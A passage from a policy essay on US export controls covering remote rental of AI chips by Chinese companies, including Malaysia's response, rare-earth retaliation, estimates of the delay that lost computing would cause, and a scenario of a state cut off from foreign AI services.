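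**Host countries** lose business. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned computing in contracts of five to seven years, and that the region's data-centre market could exceed $30 billion by 2030. Malaysia first told operators to comply. It also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they apply when a data centre serves third parties (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026)), which is the main question for companies that rent out computing.

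By December Malaysia's position had hardened a little. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. He said Malaysia had concerns about the rule but also had to consider the American companies that invest in its semiconductor industry. Malaysia can't force BIS to license a shipment, so his refusal doesn't exempt a Chinese-backed data centre from the rule. But BIS needs local inspectors and records to find out who is using the machines, and an unwilling government can be slow to provide them.

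Nvidia goes further and warns that the United States could lose the whole region. In August 2026 it blamed export controls for having "forfeited the world's second-largest commercial market to foreign competitors", and said America could not afford "to lose all of Asia next". Tan takes this risk seriously, because foreign-owned data centres may prefer Chinese chips if American ones come with expensive checks on customers. But Tan also notes that Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of AI chips to export, so for now a Malaysian operator that gave up Nvidia would have trouble finding enough chips to fill its data centre. The danger will grow if Chinese factories catch up, since analysts expect the region's market for rented data-centre space to grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years.

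**Retaliation** by China has already made the United States retreat once. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and makes 93% of the magnets that depend on them, including magnets used in American weapons. When BIS extended its restrictions to half-owned affiliates of restricted companies in September 2025, China responded with broad controls on rare earths, though Tan notes that it was also responding to American tariffs. The two governments then suspended both measures.

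According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), that suspension is only partial. It covers five of the metals, some processing equipment and technology, and some battery materials. It also covers a rule that applied to foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules apply to foreign goods made with American technology. Exporters still need case-by-case licences for seven other metals, including the dysprosium and terbium in high-performance magnets, under controls China imposed in April 2025, months before the affiliates rule. Withdrawing the American measure therefore did not restore free trade in rare earths.

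China has so far responded to the rule on renting with threats rather than new controls. On 17 November 2026, its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked to settle the matter through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

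Two days later, as the rule took effect, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and spoke warmly of each other. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they still disagreed over AI chips and export controls. China later extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (The Straits Times, 2026) says Beijing was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the new rule, and that Xi wanted stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027.

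It is too early to conclude that closing the rental route will provoke little retaliation from China. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, more than five weeks before existing rental services need licences, so Beijing can renew the truce or let it lapse before any lawful customer has lost access to its chips. China has also shown that it can retaliate on a smaller scale. In June 2026 it put ten American companies on its export control list and restricted 46 from government procurement, according to *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026).

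The affiliates rule best supports the argument that export controls are futile, because Washington has suspended it twice rather than accept the consequences of enforcing it. Rented chips don't yet support that argument. If BIS quietly approves most licences after the truce talks, that would also be evidence for it.

### Does restriction buy a useful delay?

Most supporters of the controls don't expect them to stop China altogether. They make a more modest argument:

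1. The remaining routes are dearer, smaller and less certain than owning chips.
2. The amount of computing a developer has goes a long way to deciding who leads.
3. A lead of a few months is worth having.

For a single training run, renting can be as good as owning. But a lawful renter now doesn't know whether BIS will license its provider, and a company planning two years of work can't easily estimate that risk. Smaller companies can also rent only limited amounts of computing. Tan describes INF Tech's 2,300 chips as enough to adapt leading models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. That is true of the largest models, but by the estimates given earlier, in about three weeks those chips could do as much computing as was used to train DeepSeek V3.

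A simple formula gives an idea of how much delay a loss of chips would cause. Suppose that the computing needed for a leading model grows by a factor of g each year, and that nothing else matters. If a country's supply falls from C to C′, its developers reach each new level later by

delay in years = log(C / C′) / log(g).

On ChinaTalk's central estimates, losing every rented chip would cut China's total from 2.84 million H100e to 1.82 million. If g is 4, the delay is log(1.56) / log(4) = 0.32 years, or about four months. If China lost only half the rented chips, the delay would be a little under two months. With slower growth (g = 2.5), the delay would be about six months for losing all the rented chips and two and a half months for losing half.

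The formula probably overestimates the delay. With g at 4 and an American lead of five to one in computing, it predicts that Chinese models should trail by 14 months, about twice what most observers estimate. Chinese developers must be making up the difference in other ways, such as training more efficiently, using distillation, or devoting a larger share of their chips to their best models. Losing all rented chips might therefore set them back two or three months instead of four.

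A national average also obscures how much some companies depend on renting. Moonshot expects much longer gaps between its major models if it loses foreign computing, whereas a company with its own data centres might barely be affected. Losing foreign computing could therefore reduce the number of serious Chinese competitors even if the best of them stayed close behind.

If chip controls also limit distillation, as Anthropic argues, a developer short of chips can't fully compensate by copying American models.

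How much a lead of two to four months matters depends on what the AI is used for. Business customers can switch models in an afternoon, so a company with a short lead has to win it again with every release. Armed forces take years to adopt new equipment, so the delay might never affect a Chinese weapons programme. It could matter a great deal in hacking. The improvement that British officials measured in simulated attacks took only eighteen months, and four months is more than a fifth of that time. Defenders could use the delay to find and repair flaws in their software.

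People who expect AI to speed up AI research value a short lead even more, because the leading developer could use its better model to pull further ahead. If the lead doesn't grow this way, the follower stays a few months behind. The delay also has to be weighed against the time Chinese companies would gain later if it pushed them to build better chips of their own.

### Is controlled access better than denial?

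Some critics would rather keep China as a customer. Their argument is that whoever supplies a rival's AI can see what the rival is doing, stop it in an emergency, and in the meantime discourage it from building substitutes:

1. A supplier can watch the use of rented chips and hosted models.
2. A supplier can cut that use off.
3. Dependence on American technology slows the development of Chinese alternatives.

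Tan explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Providers generally say they don't monitor what customers compute, partly to protect customers' privacy, but they are technically able to. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much the government learns about Chinese laboratories from cloud providers.

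The United States may not gain much intelligence from renting computing power to Chinese companies, because they can choose where to rent it. Tan thinks they most likely prefer data centres in third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily from those in the United States. Chinese developers have therefore made the least use of the data centres that American agencies could monitor most easily.

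The November 2026 rule appears to leave a gap for data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company that loses its chips in Malaysia could look for replacements in Virginia. Six months before the rule, Tan warned that closing only the foreign route would encourage this move, and favoured closing both. But for someone who wants to watch Chinese developers, the move would be an improvement. Congress seems likely to side with Tan, since the Remote Access Security Act covers both routes. In McCormick's words, remote access and physical possession should "face equivalent scrutiny".

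Gomes (2026) makes a general case for supervised access in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, focusing mainly on poorer countries and downloadable models. Gomes argues that restriction without a supervised alternative moves people from places where someone can partly audit them to places where nobody can. One example is a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

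The example gives the argument less support than it first appears to, because smugglers still found buyers even though renting the same chips abroad was legal throughout those eight months. Gomes accepts that some people will evade oversight whatever the alternative, and they are presumably the customers who worry intelligence agencies most.

A customer that is cut off keeps any model it has already trained, and the power to cut customers off weakens with use. Tan writes that Washington "can pull this lever only once", because once the Chinese government has seen its companies lose foreign computing, it will make sure they don't rely on it again. Beijing's restrictions on importing the H20 are a small precedent.

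"Only once" may be too strong. BIS decides on licences one at a time, so it can refuse a provider that serves a military supplier, approve one that serves a shopping site, and offer to reconsider. Several small threats may therefore remain effective when a single big one would not. But companies that haven't yet been refused can take each refusal as a warning, and use the time before their own review to train models and bring the weights home.

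The evidence on domestic substitutes is mixed. Nvidia contends that access to American computing ties foreign developers to American technology. A company that has written its software for Nvidia's chips must rework it to use Huawei's, and has little reason to do so while it can rent Nvidia's better chips. Advocates of controls answer that the same access gives Chinese developers time to catch up with American models. Both can be true, because developers can keep relying on American chips while their models catch up.

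Beijing is not leaving the choice to its companies, however. Tan reports that the government has required them to adopt more home-grown chips, responded without enthusiasm to the offer of H200s, and considered limiting imports. American generosity can't create much dependence if the Chinese government refuses the chips. (Tan thinks rented chips are one reason it could afford to, which would make renting a cause of lower dependence on American hardware.)

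Tighter restrictions may not speed up Chinese chipmaking much in the short run either. Huawei could already sell more AI chips than Chinese factories can make. Those factories lack the most advanced machines, which fall under separate controls, and more demand for chips wouldn't get them those machines. Over five or ten years, the additional revenue and government support would probably make more difference. Controlled access therefore has a stronger case as a long-term policy, but only if Washington rarely cuts customers off, even though its power to do so is supposed to make the policy safe.

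### A state that rents all its AI

A hypothetical state has no AI chips of its own. Its companies train models in foreign data centres, its ministries and army use hosted models, and all the suppliers are subject to one foreign government. The two governments are heading for a confrontation, perhaps over an island or a shipping lane. Just before it begins, the foreign government orders the suppliers to cut off all these services.

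How badly this hurts depends on what the state has put away beforehand.

| What the state has kept | In the first weeks | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Every AI service stops | It has no AI unless it finds another supplier |
| Software and documents that AI produced | Finished work is still usable, but nobody can extend it with AI | The software needs repairs, which people have to make |
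| Model weights, but no chips | Very little works until it finds machines | It runs an old model on borrowed or smuggled chips |
| Weights and a few servers | The army and other important users carry on | Their model is a year out of date |
| Weights and large data centres | Most users carry on | It has trained new models, though fewer |

The threat of a cut-off is most effective against a state that has kept none of the technology for itself. Its rulers know how badly a cut-off would hurt, so they may give way before the supplier has to act.

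Escaping that position takes surprisingly few chips. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. A single server with eight H200s has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model and answer requests. Seven such servers need 56 chips, the same number that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities and research institutes. They could help a military staff analyse intelligence, plan operations and look for flaws in an opponent's software for the few weeks that a crisis might last, though they couldn't run a national chatbot or train the next leading model.

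So the supplier has to act before the state finishes training its model. But a year before a crisis, the supplier's government may have no good reason to act, its companies want the revenue, and a sudden order might start the confrontation sooner. A careful customer will have copied the trained model by the time the reason is obvious.

China already has the weights and data centres listed in the last row of the table, and would probably keep most of its computing without rented chips. Ending its access to rented chips would slow future training but would not deprive it of AI in the first weeks of a crisis. If the purpose is to limit China's use of AI in those weeks, the restrictions on smuggled chips and chipmaking machines matter more than the rule on renting.

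The states that come closest to the top row are mostly smaller and often friendly. Their companies use American hosted models and American clouds, and many of them have few chips of their own. The June 2026 shutdown of Fable cut off businesses in such countries, while China, which Anthropic doesn't serve, officially had no access to lose. An allied government that doesn't want to be cut off the same way can buy a few servers and download a model with published weights. Many of the best such models are Chinese.
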